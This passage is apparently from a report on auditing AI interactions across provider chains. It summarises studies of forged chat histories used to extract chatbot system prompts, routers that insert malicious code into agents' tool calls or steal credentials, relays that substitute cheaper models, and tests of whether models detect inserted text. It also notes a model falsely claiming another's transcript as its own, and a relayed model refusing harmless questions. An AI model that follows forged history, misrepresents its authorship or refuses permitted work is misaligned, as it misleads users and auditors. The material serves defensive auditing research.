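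Complete-chain records last only as long as the shortest retention period in the chain, just as their number depends on the lowest sampling rate. This affects routine audits as well as complaints. If an auditor collected records once a quarter, a model provider with a 30-day retention period would already have deleted about two thirds of them, even if every company had sampled by the same R. The auditor would have to collect them monthly, or the companies would have to agree in advance to keep the sampled records until they were collected.

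### Privacy and the case for longer retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose for it requires. The AI Act does not override this limit. The Omnibus restates that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles on special uses of personal data.

A conversation about a refund may mention an address, a card number or an illness that explains a late return. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring model training, and that the law on monitoring queries is less developed than the technology. Keeping records for longer also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

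The argument for keeping more records is that some harms emerge late and nobody can restore a deleted record. A job applicant may learn a year after her rejection that an AI system had been giving people like her lower scores. CEN's proposed rule for irreversible harm follows the same reasoning, but a model provider would have to follow it only if a contract required it. The Act gives the company behind a high-risk application a legal reason to keep its logs. A model provider that wanted to keep every prompt for six months to help future auditors would need another justification, and customers who had negotiated zero data retention would object.

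A model provider could keep every record briefly and a consistent sample for longer. With a million interactions a day and a 30-day period, it would hold 30 million records at any time. Keeping 1% of each day's records until day 183 would add 10,000 × 153 = 1.53 million, or about 5%. If the other companies selected by the same R, the auditor would have matching records for six months. The application provider couldn't do the same if the assistant were high-risk. Article 19 appears to cover all the logs the system generates, so deleting 99% of them after a month would breach the six-month minimum unless another law required the deletion.

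A 1% sample is little help to a particular customer who complains. The shop could, however, send her trace ID along the chain and ask every company to preserve that one interaction, which wouldn't affect anyone else's privacy. The request would have to arrive before the shortest retention period ended, so under zero data retention it would always be too late. The provider might still keep a hash of each prompt if its contracts allowed that. The auditor could then check the gateway's copy against the hash, but couldn't recover the prompt from the hash if that copy had been deleted.

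### Who has to keep the records coherent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also discusses who should do this work. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask agent developers to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans. Deployers should configure the logging and protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that assigns tasks and passes results along) has to keep the audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

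In the refund chain, this role fits the application best, because it decides whether to carry out the model's tool calls. The application can create the trace ID and R and send them to the gateway and the payment company, but it can't force the gateway to forward them or see how the gateway and the model provider edit the prompt. The gateway also does some orchestration when it switches to a different model or host, so the gateway and the application could each claim that the other was responsible. The practical guidance on auditability gives no separate task to model developers or cloud platforms, though both have tasks under the report's principle of traceable identity. The application would therefore need contracts to obtain the records it is supposed to keep coherent.

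Bengio and colleagues also see regulators in several countries converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite Article 12 as the most explicit example, but it requires only that logging be automatic and suited to the system's purpose. It doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, and a log could serve the article's purposes without enough detail to reconstruct a particular decision.

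They also take up OpenAI's idea of giving users a ledger of what an agent did on their behalf. The shopper could then compare her own record with the application's. She could show, for example, that the assistant had promised her £40, even if the application later deleted the promise from its log.

### Recording everything: the Consolidated Audit Trail

US regulators chose complete records over sampling for the stock market. Rule 613, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2012, led to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges must report every order, including each time they route, change, cancel or execute it, by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. Each firm can use its own order numbers. When one firm passes an order to another, both report an identifier for the handover, which the database uses to join their reports.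 Firms must also synchronise their clocks, and the records must stay in the database for at least five years. Regulators can therefore trace any order through every firm that handled it, even if one of them deletes its own copy early.

When the SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, it estimated that the system would cost the industry about $2.4 billion to implement and $1.7 billion a year after that. Critics objected that a single database of investors' trades would attract hackers and enable government surveillance. The SEC partly conceded, letting firms leave out Social Security numbers in 2020 and customers' names, addresses and years of birth in 2025. Removing names would protect privacy less in AI interactions, because a prompt can identify someone by what it describes, whereas a stock order consists mostly of a security, a price and a quantity. AI companies could adopt the handover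 identifiers but keep their own records instead of using a central database. The caller's span ID in W3C's traceparent header can already serve as a handover identifier if both companies log it.

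## Field measurements of altered requests, responses and histories

AI interactions have no equivalent of the Consolidated Audit Trail, so researchers have to test deployed services from outside to find out whether text changes along a provider chain. They have tested chatbots on small websites and intermediaries that resell access to models. In most of these tests, they could see only what they sent and what came back.

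### Chatbots that trust the visitor's copy of the conversation

Many small websites get their chatbot from a plugin, ready-made software that connects the site to a commercial model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of the plugins' code and found them on 10,417 websites. To see how each plugin handles a conversation, they installed it on their own test site and inspected the network traffic.

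Because most model interfaces are stateless, some part of the chain has to store the conversation between messages. Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the websites, store it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of the history with each new message. None of the eight checked that the history was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the assistant's earlier messages or add ones it never wrote. Seven also accepted forged system messages, which developers train models to prioritize over visitors' messages.

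Kaya and colleagues found that forged messages also reached the models on live websites and often changed what they did. They picked 300 random sites that used the most popular plugin and asked each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged assistant message raised this to 55%, and adding a forged system message raised it to 56%.

### Logs of conversations that never took place

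The plugins come with a dashboard where the site's owner can read logs of past conversations. The most important finding for an audit is that none of the eight dashboards showed any sign of tampering when Kaya and colleagues forged a history. The dashboards listed the chatbot's original greeting even if the forged history had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, both genuine and forged.

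Suppose the kettle shop used such a plugin, and a shopper sent a forged history in which the assistant had promised her a £40 refund, then asked when the money would arrive. The model would receive the forged promise and might well confirm it. The shop's log would contain the standard greeting, her question and a confirmation of a refund that nobody had discussed. An auditor with only this log would probably conclude that the model had made up the promise. A signature on the log would not help the auditor, since the log was wrong from the start.

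For three of the eight plugins, the forged text appeared in the model provider's logs. The researchers could read these logs because, with those plugins, the site's owner has an account with the model provider. The companies behind the other five plugins send every request through their own accounts, so the site's owner can't see the provider's logs. For the first three, the researchers could compare what the visitor sent, what the website's log showed and what the model provider received, which is close to a complete-chain record. They would have missed every forgery if they had checked only the dashboards.

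The logs can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. Fifteen of the plugins can add relevant passages from the website to the prompt, and all but two of them omit these passages from the dashboard. The passages may include customer reviews. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen online shops that used the most popular plugin, and in 13 of them the chatbot gave details that came from a review. If a reviewer claimed that the shop always refunds late deliveries and the chatbot repeated this, the owner would see the answer in the log but not the review it came from.

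The count of 8,000 websites includes any whose pages contained a plugin's code, whether or not the chatbot worked. In a check of 200 sites from the full list, only 125 had a working chatbot. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would have had one. The most popular plugin, used on about half of the affected sites, moved its conversation histories to a server by December 2024, after Kaya and colleagues had reported the problem. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message, because some of its customers' set-ups depend on editing messages. The other six had not fixed the problem when the study came out. In April 2025, the seven plugins that still accepted forged histories were on about 5,700 websites. Nobody knows how often real visitors forge a history, since Kaya and colleagues measured only whether it was possible.

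### Routers that rewrite tool calls

An intermediary can also change the conversation and the model's response. Encryption protects the connection on either side of a router, but as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router holds the whole interaction in plain text while it handles the request.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

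| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a cloud credential that the researchers had planted | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that they had planted | 0 | 1 |

The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a secondary account based on the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's requests through it. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The researchers counted a router as inserting malicious code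 only if it had replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled.

This strict definition prevents false accusations, since routers routinely rewrite responses when they translate between OpenAI's format and Anthropic's. But the method only detects altered calls that do something unusual on the test machine, so nine is best read as a minimum. For example, the sandbox would probably not flag a router that changed a refund from £40 to £400.

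A short test could easily have missed the interference by two of the routers. One began interfering only after the first 50 requests. The other interfered only when an agent was running commands without asking its user for approval, and only in projects written in either of two programming languages. According to the blog post, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other routers may have had triggers their tests never set off.

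The routers that stole credentials may not have changed any traffic, in which case an auditor who compared the records on both sides would find that they matched. Liu and colleagues detected the theft only because they had planted the credentials themselves and could see when someone else used them.

The study found one case among 28 paid routers, which is too little data to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. If the 28 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, which includes the 2% found among free routers.

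### Intermediaries that nobody knows about

Liu and colleagues also studied how traffic reaches an untrustworthy intermediary. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where router operators meet, and they set up badly secured relays as decoys. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens. The decoys processed about two billion tokens, and 440 coding sessions ran through them, which exposed 99 credentials. According to the blog post, the users could not see that their requests passed through a researcher's decoy.

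Part of the explanation is that routers buy access from one another. In an example from the paper, a reseller buys from a wholesaler, which uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. The customer configures only the reseller's address. Hidden intermediaries like these have no reason to forward a trace ID or keep a log for an auditor.

The model provider's records may not reveal it either. After leaking the key, Liu and colleagues could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, an unrelated third party, or someone further along a chain of relays was using it. The provider's record names the account that paid for a request, whose owner may never have heard of the customer.

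Even an honest operator may be running compromised software. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM's request pipeline in March 2026, giving the code access to every request and response on the affected systems. An organization that runs its own gateway, and so trusts the gateway's log, would have been exposed in the same way.

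### Comparing relays with the official service

Unlike Liu and colleagues, who looked for attacks, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether customers of relays (another word for these intermediaries) get what they pay for. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, they tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, sent the same requests to the official services for comparison, and repeated almost all the tests 11 to 18 days later. Ten relays charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more.

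The researchers screened 3,332 responses to programming requests for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. Two reviewers checked every item the software flagged and found no injected code. The flagged items included ordinary packages that suited the task, well-known example addresses and errors made by the screening software. In the first round, 16 of the 64 flagged responses came from the official services, which shows how often automatic screening flags normal responses.

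This result is consistent with the finding of nine malicious routers. If about 2.1% of all services inserted code, as in the earlier sample, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Collecting more responses from the same 20 would not change that. Wu and colleagues also sent only single requests, executed no tool calls and planted no credentials, so their tests would not have triggered a router that acts maliciously only in long or unsupervised sessions.

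In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of these 30 calls, and the official services returned none. In the second round, there were no such calls. From what the customer can see, the relay may have dropped the prohibition, the model behind it may have ignored it, or a translation between formats may have gone wrong. The model provider's record of the incoming request would show whether the prohibition had arrived.

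Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, another sign that something had changed. For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while two relays each reported 4,416 and a third 4,418. The relays may have inserted long system prompts of their own or simply reported higher numbers. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, which had charged for the extra tokens.

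A customer cannot tell these two explanations apart, but an auditor could do so without reading any text, by checking the model provider's token count for the same request. If the provider counted 36 tokens, the relay inflated the number; if it also counted about 4,416, someone added text on the way. Even a provider with zero data retention would normally have this count.

### Tests for a substituted model

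A customer can also test whether the advertised model is the one that answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, April 2025) compares the available methods. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. At best, the answer gives the model family and developer, and a hidden system prompt can make the model name a different one.

Another method is to train a program to recognise models by their style. Earlier research reported about 98% accuracy for telling apart models from different families and about 80% for larger and smaller models of the same family. Cai and colleagues tried the method on quantised models, which store their numbers with less precision so that they are cheaper to run. Its accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

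A third method collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests statistically whether both sets come from the same source. This fails if the provider substitutes only some of the answers. When a quantised model supplied 20% of them, the test flagged the substitution about 5% of the time, which was no more than its intended false-alarm rate for an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

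Wu and colleagues tested models from 2026 with a different method. For each advertised model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the scores with the official service's. To find out what this method could detect, they mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran the comparison 1,000 times for each mixture. The table shows how often the comparison detected a difference.

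| Share of answers replaced | Claude Haiku 4.5 posing as Astra | GPT-6 Luna posing as Astra | GPT-6 Luna posing as Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A relay could answer a quarter of all Astra requests with Luna and pass the test 96% of the time. If anything, these numbers overstate how well the test detects substitution, because Wu and colleagues picked the questions using the same cheaper models' answers.

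In the first round of the real test, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten differed from the official service on at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is unproven. One relay's Opus 5 differed most, getting 41% of the answers right while the official service got all of them right.

A low score can have causes other than substitution. One relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, and the difference disappeared when the refusals were excluded. Another relay wrapped requests in instructions meant for programming, which may have affected the answers. In an early pilot, Opus 5's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an instruction to decline questions it couldn't answer. An added instruction with this much effect may matter as much to an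 auditor as a substituted model.

### What log-probabilities add

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next and then picks one. Services that report log-probabilities return the logarithms of some of these numbers along with the text, which makes small differences between models much easier to see.

Suppose the advertised model begins its answer with "Yes" 62% of the time and a quantised version does so 58% of the time. A customer who saw only the text would need roughly 2,350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If she also received log-probabilities, each answer would include the model's probability of starting with "Yes". She would then need far fewer requests, though still more than one per model because the probability varies slightly between runs.

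This makes it affordable to track a service over time. The customer sends the same short prompt every hour and compares the log-probabilities with earlier ones. A lasting shift suggests that the model or the software running it has changed. She can't tell whether the original model was the advertised one unless she has measurements from a trusted copy. Wu and colleagues describe the same limitation for border-input tracking, another method of detecting changes in a model service.

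In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that seven of 11 providers returned log-probabilities for at least one token, while Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius returned none. An intermediary could also remove or alter the log-probabilities, just as it can alter the text. A dishonest provider can also easily recognise a fixed tracking prompt.

### From a test to a particular refund

All of these tests estimate how a service treats requests in general. If the shop's gateway sends a random quarter of its requests to a cheaper model, a good test may reveal this, but the chance that the cheaper model handled this shopper's refund is still only one in four. The auditor can't find out which model handled it by sending more test requests.

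A later test of a relay doesn't establish what it served earlier. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model that Wu and colleagues tested twice, nine differed from the official service in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second. Through one relay, Astra scored slightly better than the official service at first and about 25 percentage points worse less than three weeks later. Some of its answers placed past events in the future, but other answers to the same questions were correct. This would be consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often the official service would appear to differ from itself.

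Even if the auditor knew for certain which model had answered, she wouldn't know whether the prompt it received still included the £15 refund. To find that out, she needs the record kept by the company that ran the model.

### Small services and large providers

None of these samples represents the whole market. Kaya and colleagues left out the chatbot platforms that larger businesses use, such as Zendesk and Intercom. Liu and colleagues drew most of their routers from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and included no enterprise services. Wu and colleagues did not choose their relays at random, and they included only relays with an English website, payment by card or PayPal and a minimum deposit of no more than $15. They cite two other studies. One measured ten gateways, and the other identified 17 unofficial services but tested only three.

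The findings show more about what an intermediary can do than about how often it happens. Most of the free routers that Liu and colleagues tested run on one of two open-source packages. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads for one of these packages, New API. Multiplying that number by the share of malicious routers would be meaningless, because the operator, not the package, makes a router malicious. Wu and colleagues keep the names of the relays private, so customers cannot look up which ones failed their tests. They also withhold the full responses, which other researchers would need to check the scoring.

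A large model provider has more to lose from getting caught than an anonymous reseller, and its customers may have contracts they can enforce. These are reasons to expect better behaviour, but these studies did not test for it. Wu and colleagues judged the relays against the official services, so their comparison could not have shown a model provider changing requests or substituting models for all of its customers.

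## Experiments on detecting an altered transcript

Kaya and colleagues could recognise the forged histories in their study because they had written them. An auditor may have only one copy of a conversation, for example because the model provider deleted its log after 30 days. If that copy shows the assistant promising a refund, the auditor needs to know whether the model wrote the promise. In 2026, researchers tested three ways to check without a trusted copy for comparison: asking the model, scanning the text for signs of tampering, and sending the same input again to see whether the same output comes back.

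### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

Prefilling means writing part of a model's answer for it and having the model continue from there. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell such text from its own. In March 2026, Africa, Souly and colleagues reported in *Prefill awareness* that this ability was shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets, and that models rarely mentioned prefilled text unprompted in normal conversation. Recent Claude models were a partial exception.

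The same four researchers and two others then published a larger study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). They began with 1,527 trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rephrasings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. The researchers inserted an argument for the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. They then asked the model whether any of its previous text had been inserted.

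Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the insertions in its reasoning but only 9% of the forged earlier turns, which are the closest case to a forged promise. It never denied writing text that it had written. In another 28% of the forged-turn cases, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the forgery, so a reversed preference in a transcript can also be weak evidence of tampering.

For an auditor, a model's answer of "not me" is therefore much stronger evidence than "me". If the rates from this test applied to a transcript she considered equally likely to be forged or genuine, "not me" would make forgery almost certain, while "me" would lower its probability only from 50% to about 48%.

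A careful forger could evade detection more often than these tests suggest. Four of the models detected insertions at better than chance, but three of those were worse at it when the inserted text agreed with their own preference. A forged promise to refund a broken kettle might be similarly hard to detect, because a shop's assistant could well have written it.

More leading questions raised the detection rate for altered reasoning to as much as 95%, but the format of these forgeries made them easier to spot. Where an interface didn't allow text to be inserted in the hidden reasoning, Wang and colleagues put a visible reasoning block in the answer instead. Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning.

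### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

In a second experiment, six models judged whether 17,835 transcripts of coding tasks, other agent tasks and everyday chats were their own or another model's. The table shows results for three of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on its own transcripts and its accuracy on other models' transcripts, so guessing gives 50%.

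| Model and type of transcript | Standard question | No mention of insertion | Asked to reason first | Told how insertion works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | 49.8% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
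| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

An auditor couldn't know in advance which wording to use. Some of the correct answers also had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The researchers' own software introduced another clue by sometimes appending hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The software's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An auditor should therefore read the raw request, because a log viewer may leave out text that affected the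 model.

Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, after replacing one assistant message in some of them and leaving the rest unchanged. They measured how often each model rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying which sentences were foreign, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

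When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced an assistant message with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it did so without mentioning the passage. A model's failure to object is therefore no evidence that the transcript is genuine.

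### Scanning the text or checking a stored hash

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, built a test harness, software that runs the same attacks against different defences. They divide the text that reaches a model by its route. The history store holds earlier turns, the content channel brings in documents and tool results, and the prompt channel carries the current instructions. In the refund case, the history store would hold yesterday's promise, the content channel would bring in the order details, and the prompt channel would carry the shopper's new message.

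Each route has a check. The application hashes the history after every turn and compares the hash before the next turn. It also compares the source of outside content with a list of expected sources, and it filters suspicious instructions.

The coverage theorem, which concerns attacks that need only one change to one of these routes, states that the hash check catches every change to the stored history and never flags an unchanged one. The source check catches outside content whose record of origin is missing or forged, but not false content from a source on the list. The history result follows directly from how hashes work. For instructions, there is only an informal argument that no filter can catch every attack without also blocking legitimate requests, because two differently worded prompts can have the same effect on a model, and nobody can tell without running the model.

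In tests covering 3,249 sessions, checking the history against a stored hash revealed all 126 changes with each of two models and caused no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. The theorem guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. Four older defences, which look for suspicious wording and keep no hash, caught only 10% of the changed histories and flagged 35% to 50% of clean sessions. They were designed to stop malicious instructions, and each was tested on only 20 clean sessions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a wording filter has nothing suspicious to detect when a changed history consists entirely of ordinary sentences.

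The hash check has three important limits:

- **The hash must be safe.** When the attacker also replaced the stored hash, the check caught none of 20 changes. The theorem assumes that whoever stores the hashes is honest, but in an audit that may be the company under suspicion.
- **An attacker can spread a false claim over several harmless-looking fragments.** None of the checks reacted in 120 such sessions. With Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of replies that adopted the claim rose from 19.5% with three fragments to 34.1% with ten.
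- **An authentic history can be false.** As Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge, a system can store and sign a false statement correctly.

### Whether the altered passage mattered

An auditor who suspects a passage but can't prove it was forged may still want to know whether it affected the outcome. *When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using airline and retail customer service conversations. Each conversation had three versions: the original history, the same history with a misleading passage added, and a summary containing only reliable information. All three had the same latest request, available tools and correct next step.

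In one example, an airline assistant has to update a booking. The misleading version contains an earlier failed tool call that used the field name `paymentId`, while the tool requires `payment_id`. The failed call did not change the booking, but a model may copy the wrong name. Other passages mention a different customer's details or claim without evidence that a task is complete.

The table shows results on 2,375 test cases. The score averages how often the model made the right tool call when one was needed and how often it made no call when none was needed.

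| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Reliable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9% | 58.3% | 66.1% |

With the altered history, the smallest model got wrong 32.1% of the decisions it had got right with the original. When the added passage used an outdated format, the model copied that format 65.8% of the time. The models tested are small or built for speed, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. Human reviewers approved 93.7% of a sample of 1,000 cases, so some cases have an unnatural passage or a questionable answer marked as correct.

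The benchmark doesn't test whether models can detect an alteration, and their mistakes would not reveal one, since all four also made many mistakes with the original history. But an auditor could adapt the method by running the refund conversation with and without the £15 in the history and comparing the amounts the model proposes to pay. She would need both versions of the text and a model that behaves consistently from one run to the next.

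### Sending the recorded input again

To replay a record, an auditor sends the recorded input to the same model and checks whether the recorded output returns. Even if replay works perfectly, it tests only the step from input to output. If a shopper forged yesterday's promise and the model then confirmed it, replaying the forged history may well produce the same confirmation. To test the promise itself, the auditor would have to replay yesterday's request.

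Replay is also unreliable on shared services. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a model to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems, and they preregistered how consistent its judgments had to be. In one test, the model ranked ten candidates. When they sent 100 byte-identical requests again the next day, agreement between the two sets of rankings was 0.78, far below the required 0.99.

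The record-keeping was close to perfect. Every request arrived, every answer had the right format, the request hashes matched, and the recorded service details stayed the same. An auditor who examined only these logs would have found nothing wrong.

In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 for repeats on different days, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from the provider changing the model overnight. Four providers in three jurisdictions had median agreements between 0.74 and 0.88, and none of the technical details they returned with their answers predicted which would be more stable.

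A likely cause is that servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this effect. The software helped while the server was quiet, but simultaneous requests increased disagreement 8.4-fold.

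The task was close to a worst case, because many of the candidates were nearly tied and a single changed token could alter the whole ranking. A refund request with one obvious answer should be more stable. But even a modest failure rate makes a mismatch weak evidence of forgery. Suppose one in 100 records is forged, forged records never replay correctly, and genuine ones fail to replay one time in five. Out of 10,000 records, 100 forged and 1,980 genuine ones would fail, so only about one mismatch in 21 would come from a forgery.

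The auditor could improve on this by replaying the request many times and comparing only the details that matter, such as the refund amount. If the record shows a £400 refund and none of 100 replays produces one, she can be about 95% confident that the model proposes £400 less than 3% of the time. This holds only if the provider still runs the same model under similar conditions. Even then, the recorded refund could be a rare output, so the replays would justify an investigation but would not alone prove the record false.

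### Edits that users want

Some people change a transcript for good reasons. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, built a chat program that lets users ask for changes to the conversation so far. A user who asked about economic output in 2021 but meant 2022 could tell the program to correct the year. A model then rewrites the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers, and the new version replaces the old one.

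Seventeen people, 15 of them technology professionals, tried this program and a standard chat on three tasks: correcting an error, adding a condition and removing a digression. They preferred the editable version on all five measures: they found the transcript cleaner, the current assumptions clearer and corrections easier to make, they were more confident that the chatbot would follow their corrections, and they felt less need to start again. The differences were statistically significant, but Barry and Hines treated each participant's three tasks as separate observations, which overstates the certainty. In three example conversations, editing cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238.

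The study didn't address security or accountability, and Barry and Hines leave both open. To an auditor, a rewritten transcript would look like a forgery, because the model provider would receive a history containing assistant messages it had never sent, just as it would if a shopper had invented a promise. Treating every mismatch as tampering would lead to accusations against ordinary users, but ignoring mismatches would let forgers through.

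An audit format therefore needs a way to declare an edit. Suppose the shopper gave the wrong order number and asked the assistant to correct it throughout the conversation. The application could add an entry like this one, with shortened hashes:

```
event                    transcript_edit
time                     2026-10-07T14:12:09Z
requested_by             shopper
instruction              "Change my order number to 1187"
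rewritten_by             model-b
turns_changed            1, 2, 4
transcript_hash_before   5ac210
transcript_hash_after    b83f6e
```

If the history in the next request matches the second hash, the entry accounts for the difference from the earlier responses. If the history has changed without a matching entry, the auditor has found an undeclared edit. Similar entries could record automatic changes, such as a gateway compressing the history or a provider removing old tool results.

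A company could add such an entry to the format Birkholz and colleagues proposed, but other companies would have to interpret it the same way. Rewritten assistant messages would also need a label so nobody later mistakes them for the model's original words.

A declared edit can still be dishonest. Someone could rewrite an assistant message to include a £40 promise and describe the change as a correction. To judge the edit, the auditor would need the earlier text as well as its hash. The application could keep that text under restricted access, but if the shopper made the edit to remove her card number or a medical detail, the application may have to delete the original. The entry would then show when the message was changed and at whose request, but not the original text.

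## Prototypes that make records tamper-evident

A log entry that records an edit is of little use if the company that wrote it can later delete it unnoticed. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect the deletion, though it doesn't prevent it. In 2026, researchers built several prototypes that use hashes, signatures or sealed hardware to make records of AI interactions tamper-evident.

An auditor wants a log to have integrity, completeness and truth, and the prototypes mainly provide integrity. Integrity means that nobody has changed a record since a certain moment, completeness means that no record is missing, and truth means that the records describe what happened. If the shop's application logs a £40 refund when it paid £400, and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the log has integrity but isn't true. If the application never logs the refund, the log is incomplete, even if every entry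 in it is intact and true.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose the application stores three records about the refund. In a hash chain, it hashes each record together with the previous hash. With invented four-digit hashes, the chain might look like this:

```
record 1: shopper reports a broken kettle        hash(0000 + record 1) = a41f
record 2: order look-up, £15 already refunded    hash(a41f + record 2) = 7c90
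record 3: model requests a refund of £40         hash(7c90 + record 3) = e25b
```

If someone changes £15 to £0 in record 2, the second hash changes. The third hash depends on the second, so it is no longer e25b. An auditor who noted e25b beforehand will see that someone has altered the log. Without that note she would see nothing wrong, because the company can recalculate every hash after changing a record. She also needs the note to detect whether the company has deleted record 3, because the first two records still form a valid chain.

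To check one record in a hash chain, the auditor has to work through every record after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root:

```
record hashes    record 1 = 52ab    record 2 = c318    record 3 = 0f6d
first pair       hash(52ab + c318) = 94e7
root             hash(94e7 + 0f6d) = d1c2
```

To prove that record 2 is in this tree, the company shows the auditor the record and two hashes, 52ab and 0f6d. She hashes the record, combines the result with 52ab and then with 0f6d, and checks that she gets d1c2. She never sees the text of records 1 and 3. In a tree of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash. The proof shows that the record is in the tree, but not that the tree contains every record it should.

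### One account, signed by both sides

Neither structure quite fits a chat on its own, because users edit earlier questions, ask for a different answer, delete conversations and switch between a phone and a laptop. *VCT* (Verifiable Conversation Transcript) combines the two structures to handle this (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The basic unit is a node, which holds one question and its answer. Its hash covers everything in the node plus the hash of the node before it:

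node hash = Hash(previous hash ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ time)

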